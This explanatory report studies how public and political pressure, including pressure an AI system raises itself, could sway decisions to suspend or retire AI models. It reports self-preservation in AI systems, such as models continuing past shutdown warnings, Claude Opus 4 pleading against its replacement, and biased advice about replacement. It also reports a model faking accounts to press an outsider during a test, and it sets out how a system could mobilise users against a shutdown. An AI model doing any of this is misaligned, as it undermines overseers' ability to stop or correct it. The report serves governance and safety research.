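# Protecting AI shutdown decisions from public and political pressure raised by the AI system

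## Shutdown decisions and the indirect route to influencing them

A shutdown decision is a decision to suspend an AI system, withdraw it from use or retire it permanently. The decider is the person or body with authority to order the shutdown, such as a chief executive, a company board, a regulator or a minister. Researchers have mostly studied whether the software would stop when an authorised person told it to. But the order may never be given, or may be reversed, if enough people want the system to keep running and can punish the decider for shutting it down. An AI system that converses with millions of people every day can affect how many of them want it to keep running. Central banks and some regulators already work under rules that shield their decisions from public and political pressure. How far similar rules could protect shutdown decisions is an open question.

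### What a shutdown can be

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) treats stopping an AI system as an institutional practice, rather than one act with one result, as the usual phrase "kill switch" suggests. He argues that any rule for stopping a system must specify what people can technically interrupt, who may order the interruption, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

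Suspension cuts off access temporarily, as when Anthropic took its Fable 5 model offline for nearly three weeks in June 2026 after a US government order. In a withdrawal from use, the developer stops offering the model to some or all users with no return date, but may keep running it internally.

Retirement is meant to end a model's service permanently, but anyone who keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it again. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make past models available again. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process.

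Deletion means destroying every copy of a model, which is hard to prove. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte and are easy to copy. A government could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still have no way to convince another government that it had done so.

These differences affect how long pressure can work. After a suspension, a withdrawal, or a retirement with the weights kept, a campaign can still succeed by getting the model switched back on. Only deletion prevents this, and deletion is hard to verify.

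Halting one agent in the middle of a task is more an operating command than a shutdown decision. But much of the evidence on how AI systems respond to being stopped comes from experiments on such commands.

### Why a system may have a reason to stay on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has argued that staying on serves the goal of a program designed to play good chess, because it plays no chess while switched off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, adds that the same logic covers almost any simple goal, apart from odd ones such as switching oneself off. The argument does not assume that the program fears death. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead", and describes a second mechanism, in which faulty learning turns staying on from a means into an end in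 itself.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley formalized the argument, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out his version. An agent faces a shutdown button that someone will press with probability *g* if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower that probability to *f* or raise it to *h*. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent, that it plans by reasoning backwards from later choices, and that it cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has tampered with the button. It follows that the agent will reliably choose to lower the probability whenever it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed.

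The theorem still applies if a committee replaces the button, because it doesn't specify how *g* falls to *f*. The agent could cut a wire, persuade the committee's chair, or persuade ten thousand customers to write to the chair. The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is indifferent to its own tampering, and some proposed remedies work by dropping that assumption.

In a related result, Alexander Turner and colleagues found that agents that choose optimally in a simulated environment tend to avoid the shutdown state for most possible goals, because shutdown leaves them no further options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that a separate argument is needed to show that avoiding shutdown would lead to disempowering people.

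Thorstad doubts that any of this establishes as much as its proponents want. A system may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, so showing that staying on helps with one goal does not show that it helps with the whole set. Gallow takes a middle position in *Instrumental Divergence*, arguing that even if an agent's desires are drawn at random, instrumental reasoning biases it towards certain kinds of choice, including choices that preserve its desires. Such a bias is weaker than a near-certainty, but it would still matter across many systems and many years.

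The experimental results are mixed too. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models by inserting stop requests into recorded work sessions. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions drawn from real developers' work. Where the models gave a reason, it was often that the request looked suspicious or that the task came first, which resembles reluctance to stop work more than self-preservation.

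Thorstad reads an earlier experiment in a similar way. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that the three most capable of thirteen models kept working past a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of trials. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. The tests are evidence that current systems sometimes carry on when told to stop, but not that a system would set out to win over the public, which would require influencing many people over weeks or months.

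### Direct and indirect persuasion

Direct persuasion targets whoever decides whether to shut the system down. The formal literature mostly addresses this case. *Human Control* (2023), for example, models a system whose earlier action can influence the one human who will then request a shutdown or let the system proceed. Direct persuasion has also appeared in testing. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reports that when Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that planned to replace it, the model showed a strong preference for ethical means of avoiding replacement, such as "emailing pleas to key decisionmakers".

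*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's advice changes when its own replacement is at issue. Each of 23 models compared an old system with a somewhat better new one, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new. The bias score is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, and replacing it when it was the new one. An adviser who looked only at the figures would score about zero. Most of the models scored above 40%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%. In the role of the old system, biased models cited switching costs and operational risks that they dismissed as negligible in the other role, and they did so most when the new system was better by less than two percentage points. The score may partly reflect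 a readiness to argue for whichever side the prompt assigns, but a board relying on the system would still get slanted advice.

Indirect persuasion reaches the decider through third parties such as users, staff, journalists or politicians. One familiar argument, that users depend on the system, can be made directly or indirectly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) lists appeals to users' dependence among the practical-sounding objections by which a model may resist a shutdown. The decider can weigh or discount this argument when it comes from the system, but it is much harder to discount when users make it themselves.

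*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) suggests that AI systems might gather public support through emotional attachment, which is the indirect route, or might directly convince their developers to grant them more autonomy. Research has given the direct route more attention. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) call persuasion of the mass public important but leave it to social scientists, and work through five scenarios inside AI companies. Yet a company can stop a model from writing to its board far more easily than it can stop the model's users from doing so.

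### The four links of the indirect route

The indirect route has four steps. First, the system shapes what people believe or feel. Second, some of those people become a constituency, meaning people who want that particular system kept running and are willing to act on that. Third, they act, and fourth, the decider faces negative consequences or receives a signal as a result.

Companion chatbots show how the chain can start. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described AI companions that said they needed their users, which left the users feeling responsible for the companions' wellbeing. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites reports of companions that said they were hurt by or afraid of deletion. But the belief that starts the chain can also be level-headed and correct, as when staff who have built their working day around a system know they would miss it.

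Users' attachment to an AI system is not enough to make them a constituency that could influence a shutdown decision. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed an online community in which about 27% of discussions were mainly about model changes. Many users responded to these changes by saving their conversations and trying to rebuild the companion on a newer model, private ways of coping that the people deciding on a shutdown would not notice.

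Whether people act depends on their alternatives. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, leaving a service, from voice, staying and trying to change it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) draws on studies of social media platforms in which collective protest became more likely when the company decided alone, offered few channels for complaint and was hard to leave. All three conditions can hold when a developer withdraws a model. If the weights are secret, no rival can supply the same model, so users cannot get it back by leaving and can only try to change the developer's decision.

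At the last link in the chain, attachment can "give platform decisions economic force", as *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) puts it. This happened in August 2025, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users after a backlash. People drop out at every link, but the chain starts with a great many users. If a system has 100 million users and one in ten thousand writes a letter, the decider receives ten thousand letters.

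### Four origins of the same pressure

A decider cannot tell from those letters how the chain began. The system may have run a deliberate campaign. Levy and colleagues recount that during a cybersecurity test in late July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model opened fake accounts, used one to endorse what another had submitted, and emailed the maintainer of a software project to press for approval. It was trying to pass the test, but a campaign against a shutdown could use the same methods.

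The pressure may instead come from attachment that training produced without aiming to. Developers tune chat models partly on what users like, and many users like warmth and agreement. A model tuned this way can gather defenders even if nothing in it is directed at avoiding shutdown. It may even help them organise, since a model that goes along with whatever its users want will draft a petition for its own return if they ask. Selection could strengthen the effect over time if developers keep models with devoted followings in service longer than other models.

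Or the developer may be campaigning for its product. Anthropic publicly contested the order that took Fable 5 offline, as a company is entitled to do. Barnett lists company influence separately from public support and dependence among the political obstacles to restraining AI. He considers company influence reversible and public dependence difficult to reverse, and says each makes the other worse.

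Finally, people may protest spontaneously, because they are losing something they value or because they think the decision is wrong. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expect that as people become more emotionally attached to AI systems, some may seek to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons.

Each source of pressure calls for a different response. A deliberate campaign by the system is a strong reason to shut it down. Attachment that training produced by accident is a reason to change the training and ease the transition. Lobbying by a developer is familiar, and disclosure rules can deal with some of it. Spontaneous protest deserves to be considered. In practice these sources will mix, and the developer, which has its own interest in the outcome, holds most of the records that would help separate them (conversation logs, training data,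 campaign spending).

### Pressure as threat and as evidence

Pressure is a threat when a decision-maker could lose something by resisting it. A minister can lose office, a company can lose revenue, and a laboratory can lose staff who resign in protest. These losses do not depend on whether the protesters are right, so a decision-maker who gives in to avoid them has learned nothing about whether the system was safe.

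The same pressure can also be evidence of harm, because shutdowns do hurt people. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) cites studies of the companion apps Replika and Soulmate in which changes to the underlying model caused users significant emotional harm, and Anthropic lists the loss to users who value a particular model among the drawbacks of retiring one. Perez gives an older example from industry. In some process plants, an abrupt stop can cause the release of dangerous material that it was meant to prevent, so the law leaves the shutdown sequence to trained operators. Likewise, the people who work with an AI system every day may know better than the decision-maker what would break without it.

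How much a decider should learn from an outcry depends on how much more likely an outcry that size is if the shutdown would do serious harm than if it would not. If it is four times as likely, the decider should multiply their odds of serious harm by four. If the AI system can raise the same outcry in both cases, the volume of protest carries no information about harm. Specific reports are more informative. If a clinic writes that it has no other way to schedule dialysis, someone can check that claim, regardless of who encouraged the clinic to write.

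### The two forms of insulation

Insulation means rules that protect a decider from reprisal by outsiders or limit what reaches the decider before a decision. Fixed terms of office, for example, protect central bankers from reprisal. Rules that limit what reaches a decider might bar private contact with interested parties or send all submissions through staff who check them.

Levy and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which changes what a person believes about a fixed reality, from incentivisation, which changes the reality the person has to respond to. This distinction closely fits the two forms of protection. Protection from reprisal deals with incentives. It removes much of what the decider would suffer for an unpopular shutdown and leaves them free to read every letter, including the misleading ones. Limits on what reaches the decider deal with beliefs, but a filter strict enough to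 keep out a manufactured outcry may also keep out the clinic.

Neither form addresses the earlier links. Users will still grow attached to the system and organise, and they can lobby whoever appoints the decider or wrote the rules. A regulator with a secure post is still exposed to press coverage. A panel that hears only vetted evidence will still consider the minister's reaction if the minister can dismiss its members soon after they decide.

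## What AI systems can do to win supporters and reach officials

A conversation of about ten minutes with an AI system can move a person's opinion on a political question by around ten points on a hundred-point scale. Researchers have measured this repeatedly, and since 2025 they have also measured actions people take afterward, such as signing petitions and giving money. They know much less about whether the resulting pressure influences officials. No published experiment appears to have tested any of this on shutting down an AI system, so the closest evidence comes from British policy debates, charity appeals and a dispute over gas heaters in California.

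### Changing what people believe

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. Almost 77,000 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100, had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model told to argue for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

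OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, and for the later GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A popular AI system already has its users' attention, while a lobbyist has to buy or beg for ten minutes of somebody's time. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more in early 2026. But those people come for help with something else, and a system that kept steering the conversation towards its own future would irritate many of them.

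The models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Giving a model information about the participant added less than one point, so these data offer little support for the common fear of arguments tailored to each user's weak spots. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate. The false claims themselves did not seem to help, since one model told to use fabricated information made more of them but was no more persuasive.

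An AI system arguing against its own retirement could make many claims, for example about the cost of switching, the services that depend on it and the faults of its successor. The decision-maker's staff can check these claims one by one, but a user who hears thirty of them in ten minutes probably won't.

A small model can also be persuasive. The same researchers had a small open model write at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat a much larger version of GPT-4o. Switching a system off would therefore not end a campaign on its behalf if its supporters could continue it with another model.

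*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled human persuaders. The researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues by vote, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

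| Human persuaders | Movement in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead came largely from speed. The AI systems replied almost instantly, with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' length and pace, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Participants' sense of whether a persuader had made things up also had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

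Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, 2,782 participants in the contest with the debaters rated their views again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Persuasion in the weeks before a shutdown decision would therefore matter far more than persuasion the year before. But users often return to an AI system, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

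The size of the effect also varies with the subject. In an experiment described in Scientific American, more than 2,000 US adults talked with a model arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. Their preferences moved by only a couple of points out of 100. Most people have thought far less about whether a developer should retire a particular model, so their opinions on that question may be easier to move. Even small effects can be useful. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 participants and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

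The system had no visible stake in the answer in any of these experiments. People might discount a machine that pleads for itself, and a decider could encourage this by pointing out the conflict of interest. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a similar warning on 2,144 Americans, who each discussed an economic misconception they held with a version of ChatGPT. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's own party made the conversation 28% less effective at correcting the misconception, so most of the persuasive effect remained. A warning about self-interest might work better or worse than one about party bias. It might work worse if people who like a system don't mind that it is arguing to stay on.

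### Getting people to act

A changed opinion puts pressure on the people deciding on a shutdown only when someone acts on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could get people to sign real petitions, on subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. Across two experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked with a model for about seven minutes. Most talked with one instructed to get them to sign a petition without revealing that aim, and the rest discussed something neutral. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by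 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The two experiments used different strategies and partly different models and petitions, so the larger effect in the second is weak evidence that models had improved.

Success in changing opinions did not predict success in getting signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instructions. The combinations that most increased support for a petition were no better than the others at getting people to sign it. The correlation was 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With so few combinations and strategies to compare, the researchers could have missed a modest relation. The result also concerns ways of persuading rather than individuals, so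 it does not show that people's opinions have nothing to do with what they sign.

The strategies also ranked differently for changing opinions and for gaining signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight for signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones added 20.6. A model free to mix all the strategies added 23.7. All of the strategies increased signatures, and the gap between the best and worst was small compared with the effect of having the conversation at all.

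For shutdown decisions, who responded may matter more than how large the effects were. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Political scientists distinguish persuasion from mobilisation, which means getting people who already agree to act. A system with millions of satisfied users could mobilise them without changing any minds, just by telling them that a decision was coming and where to send their objections.

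Suppose a system with 100 million users discussed its retirement with 1% of them, and these conversations raised petition signing by 3.2 percentage points, a quarter of the smaller effect. That would add roughly 32,000 signatures. The true figure could be far lower, because the researchers paid participants to sit through the conversation.

AI systems have also raised more money than people in experiments. In their contest between AI systems and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about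 four and a half months later, they detected neither effect. AI has a smaller advantage in one-way messages. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two experiments in which donation appeals written by language models raised only slightly more than appeals written by people.

Signing a petition and giving away part of a pound are easy. Writing a personal letter to a regulator or phoning a member of parliament takes more effort, and no comparable experiment seems to have counted how many people an AI system can get to do either. The system can reduce that effort, though, by drafting the letter.

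### Attachment as a source of supporters

If conversation mobilises mainly those who already agree, the number of people attached to a system sets a rough limit on how large its constituency could quickly become. Developers know that such people exist. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, a help page, offers advice on moving to a successor to users who value one model's character or abilities "on a personal level". (Deprecation is the industry's word for phasing a model out.)

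A few people argue publicly against retiring AI models. In *On Deprecations*, Tessera and Janus (2025), writing for their organisation, Anima Labs, contend that retiring language models is wrong because it is partly or wholly irreversible and closes off options too early. Their other arguments include the loss of research value, cultural heritage and everyday usefulness, and the possibility that models have moral status. Decision-makers can weigh most of these arguments on their merits, and none is weaker or stronger because a model encouraged someone to make it.

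It is much less clear how often attachment turns an ordinary user into an advocate. Members of the online community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* often coped in private when a model changed, yet users of GPT-4o protested loudly enough in August 2025 to get it back. Essays and open letters come from the most committed users, so researchers can learn little about other users by counting them. People who already think of AI systems as persons may also be more inclined both to seek companionship from one and to campaign for it, in which case the companionship did not cause the advocacy. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to follow a large group of users from their first months with a system, record how they use it, and see who complains or signs an open letter when the developer announces its retirement.

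The persuasion experiments may understate what users would do for an AI system they are attached to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the persuaders and participants in their contest were strangers, and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. A request from a companion that a user has talked to every evening for a year would plausibly carry more weight than the same request from an unfamiliar chatbot, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

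### Reaching officials

Letters matter to officials partly because they take effort to write. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested what happens when AI removes that effort, and described the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 they sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators on six issues, including gun control, health care and taxes. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the rest after training on the students' letters. The researchers compared how often legislators replied to each kind, assuming that a busy office would ignore messages that looked robotic.

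Legislators replied to the machine-written emails almost as often as to the others, with an overall difference of 2%. The rates were nearly identical on gun control and health policy, but the machine-written emails did worse by about 4% on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some contained mistakes that revealed how they were written, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. Current models rarely make mistakes of that kind, so the experiment is better evidence about older models. It also measured only replies, which are weak evidence that an email would change a legislator's vote.

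Kreps and Kriner contrast their emails with the cruder mass comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, in 2017. The commission received 21.7 million comments on its plans for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. An organised campaign against the rule produced more than 8 million of them, and one college student who favoured it produced 7 million with an automated script. Only 6% of all the comments were unique, which made the manipulation easy to spot, but a language model can word every letter differently.

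The most closely documented recent case is a June 2025 vote by the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in southern California. The proposed rules would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones, and the agency expected them to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

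According to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the emails came through CiviClick, which advertised itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. If so, about one in 25 of them sent a message or had one sent in their name.

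The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. It is also uncertain whether the emails swayed the board. People inside the agency thought they almost certainly had, and Klink took credit for changing the outcome, but consultants have good reason to claim success. The board was under other pressure too. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, about 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against them, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances. The margin was only two votes, so any of these could have been decisive.

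The case does show how hard it is to check whether mass emails are genuine after they arrive. According to Takemura, agency staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. Five replies were too few to establish whether the 20,000 messages were genuine, and the agency drew no conclusion. Staff found other warning signs, including several messages sent from one email address under different names, and one that thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written.

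Similar reports have come from elsewhere. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, also sent through CiviClick, and learned that the constituents named as senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told reporters they had never sent the comments air regulators received in their names. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) records a request for a criminal or civil inquiry into the South Coast emails. An "astroturf" campaign imitates grassroots support. The Sierra Club is a party to the dispute because it campaigned for the rules, but its complaint about using people's names without permission doesn't depend on whether the rules were good.

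A message from a real person may still misstate what that person said. One participant in a 2026 advocacy campaign wrote in The Contrarian that the campaign's AI program had changed their answer. If an official had phoned to ask whether this person had taken part, they could truthfully have said yes, so that question would not have exposed a changed answer.

Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have generated. In a shutdown decision, such a filter would check for the wrong thing, because most people who object to losing an AI system, including a clinic that cannot schedule dialysis without it, will probably use AI to write their objection. Whether the sender exists, agreed to the message and is telling the truth matters more than who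 chose the words. The South Coast agency is also considering a secure portal for comments, which would help verify identity and consent but not truth.

Twenty thousand letters look overwhelming to an agency that usually receives fewer than ten on an agenda item. A board deciding whether to retire a model with 100 million users would need a different standard for judging volume, because the same number of letters would represent one user in 5,000.

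### Whether models plead their own case

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models what to argue for. Someone could likewise tell a system to gather supporters against its own shutdown, or the system might do so unprompted. Evidence about unprompted attempts comes mostly from developers' own tests. Developers publish the results in system cards, which describe how a new model behaved before release.

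Claude Opus 4 preferred to avoid replacement by ethical means, but it did not always do so. Anthropic writes in its account of the Claude 4 system card that the model, like earlier ones, argued for its continued existence in fictional scenarios, especially when its successor did not share its values. When a scenario offered no other option, its aversion to being shut down led to what the company calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". Its emailed pleas to decision-makers were direct persuasion, but in a cybersecurity test in July 2026, a model used false identities to press a request on an outsider, though the model's survival was not at stake.

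A model's preference for ethical means offers only limited protection against indirect persuasion. It should rule out blackmail and invented identities, but it may not stop the model from truthfully telling a user that the developer plans to retire it next month and that customters can write in. If ten million users hear this, whoever decides whether to retire the model faces a great deal of pressure, even though the model has told no lies. Whether the model has done anything wrong depends on whether the developer allows it to raise the subject.

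Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so tests of this kind can miss behaviour that would appear later. A test could also prompt behaviour that would not occur when a developer really retires a model, because a model that recognises a contrived story about its replacement might act out the drama the story seems to call for.

Developers can try to weaken a model's motive to seek support against its shutdown. Anthropic says part of the answer is to train models to relate to retirement more positively, and it also wants to shape the circumstances so that models find less to object to. It lists potential risks to the models' own welfare among the downsides of retiring them, and has committed to holding "retirement interviews" with them. An interview lets a model openly state its objections to the company, which may reduce any reason to seek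 users' support, but published answers could also win the model sympathy.

Anima Labs doubts that training can solve the problem, because it thinks developers are unlikely to coordinate on suppressing self-preservation in their models and any such suppression would be brittle. Tessera and Janus devote an appendix to self-preservation drives in language models. Both openly oppose retirement, which is a good reason to have the question studied by people who have no position on it and don't sell the models.

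No published study shows a deployed AI system organising a campaign against its own shutdown, but few people have looked for such behaviour. Safety researchers such as Levy and colleagues have left mass persuasion to social scientists, who have mostly studied elections, policy and charity. A safe experiment would not be difficult to design. Migliarini and colleagues measured how much a model's advice to a decision-maker changed when its own replacement was at issue. Researchers could instead give the same models simulated users and let the models learn that their developer was considering retiring them. They could then record how often the models brought this up, what they asked the users to do, and whether they did as much for another model in the same position.

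## What happened when users mobilised against a shutdown

Since 2024, large numbers of people have tried to stop or reverse the removal of three digital products: the video app TikTok, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Fable 5. Larger protests did not reliably get better results. TikTok's users flooded Congress with phone calls, but Congress passed the law anyway. The app still stayed available almost without a break because a new president declined to enforce the law. GPT-4o's users got the model back in August 2025 but failed to prevent its removal six months later, even though they protested more. Fable 5 came back after nineteen days, after both a campaign by security experts and technical changes that the government had demanded.

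### TikTok's call-in campaign

TikTok is a video app that uses software to choose what each user sees, though it is not an AI model. In early 2024 it belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance and had about 170 million American users. Members of both parties in Congress feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or shape what they watched. On 5 March they introduced a bill that would bar TikTok from American app stores and hosting services unless ByteDance sold it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee was due to vote on the bill two days later.

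TikTok responded to the bill through its own app, which makes this the closest precedent for a product used to campaign against its own shutdown. Semafor reported that a pop-up asked users to "stop a TikTok shutdown" and call their representatives. Fox Business' *Congress getting ‘thousands’ of phone calls from youth after TikTok bill* reported that the notice asked users for their zip codes. Fortune (2024) reported that some congressional offices shut off their phones.

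It took very few callers to do this. Some offices told Semafor they had received as many as 50 calls. If all 435 House offices had received that many, the total would have been under 22,000, or about one call for every 8,000 American users.

The committee approved the bill by 50 votes to 0. Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) linked the unusual unanimity to members' anger at the campaign. Some congressional staff dismissed the callers as pranksters or as people who had no idea what the bill did, according to Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*. The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, said the calls had exposed how far TikTok could manipulate its users. The House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65 on 13 March. NTD's *TikTok Urges Users to Call Congress After House Passes Bill* (2024) describes a later alert that asked users to call their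 senators. Congress then attached a revised version, which gave ByteDance more time to sell, to a foreign aid package, which President Biden signed on 24 April.

The calls probably didn't cause TikTok's defeat, since the bill already had support from both parties and the White House, but they did TikTok no visible good. Lawmakers could learn little from them about whether the law would do serious harm, because TikTok would have prompted the same calls either way. But the calls were good evidence that the app could sway its users on a political question, which was one of the reasons for the bill. An AI system that openly asked its users to oppose its shutdown would have the same problem, because the request would strengthen the case for switching it off.

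TikTok then won much of what it wanted from a different decision-maker, Donald Trump. The law gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it two days before the deadline. On the evening of 18 January TikTok shut itself down in the United States and told users that Trump, then president-elect, had indicated he would work on bringing it back. The next day Trump promised a reprieve, and the app returned within hours. On 20 January, his first day in office, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. Trump extended the delay four more times. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that put the American app under a joint venture whose main investors include the software company Oracle. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%.

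New evidence doesn't explain the delay. The government had not announced that the security risk had shrunk, and Trump had tried to ban the app in 2020. By December 2024 he was crediting TikTok with helping him win young voters. Trade talks with China and the difficulty of arranging a sale probably mattered too, so the users' influence is hard to measure. If they did influence him, it was more through their numbers than their calls in March 2024, because a large user base made TikTok useful to his campaign and later gave him a reason to avoid a ban. Congress got at least part of the sale it wanted, a year late. A constituency can lose the decision and still gain a long delay if the elected official responsible for enforcement doesn't want to upset it.

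### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI made both decisions about GPT-4o on its own. It launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had by then been the default model for 451 days, the longest run of any model since the original ChatGPT.

Users objected mostly in public, on X and Reddit. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from between 6 and 14 August. They came from only 381 accounts, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Of these protest posts, about 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both.

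Lai also looked at what turned personal complaints into political ones. Of the 31 posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced" or "imposed", about half also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern. Thirty-one posts are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that users were protesting partly against the way OpenAI had withdrawn the model. A developer could avoid some of that anger by changing how it withdraws a model, without changing the decision to withdraw it.

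Three days after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman gave way and promised to bring back GPT-4o, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The model returned as an option for paying users. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technologies, and that suddenly withdrawing models users relied on for work had been a mistake.

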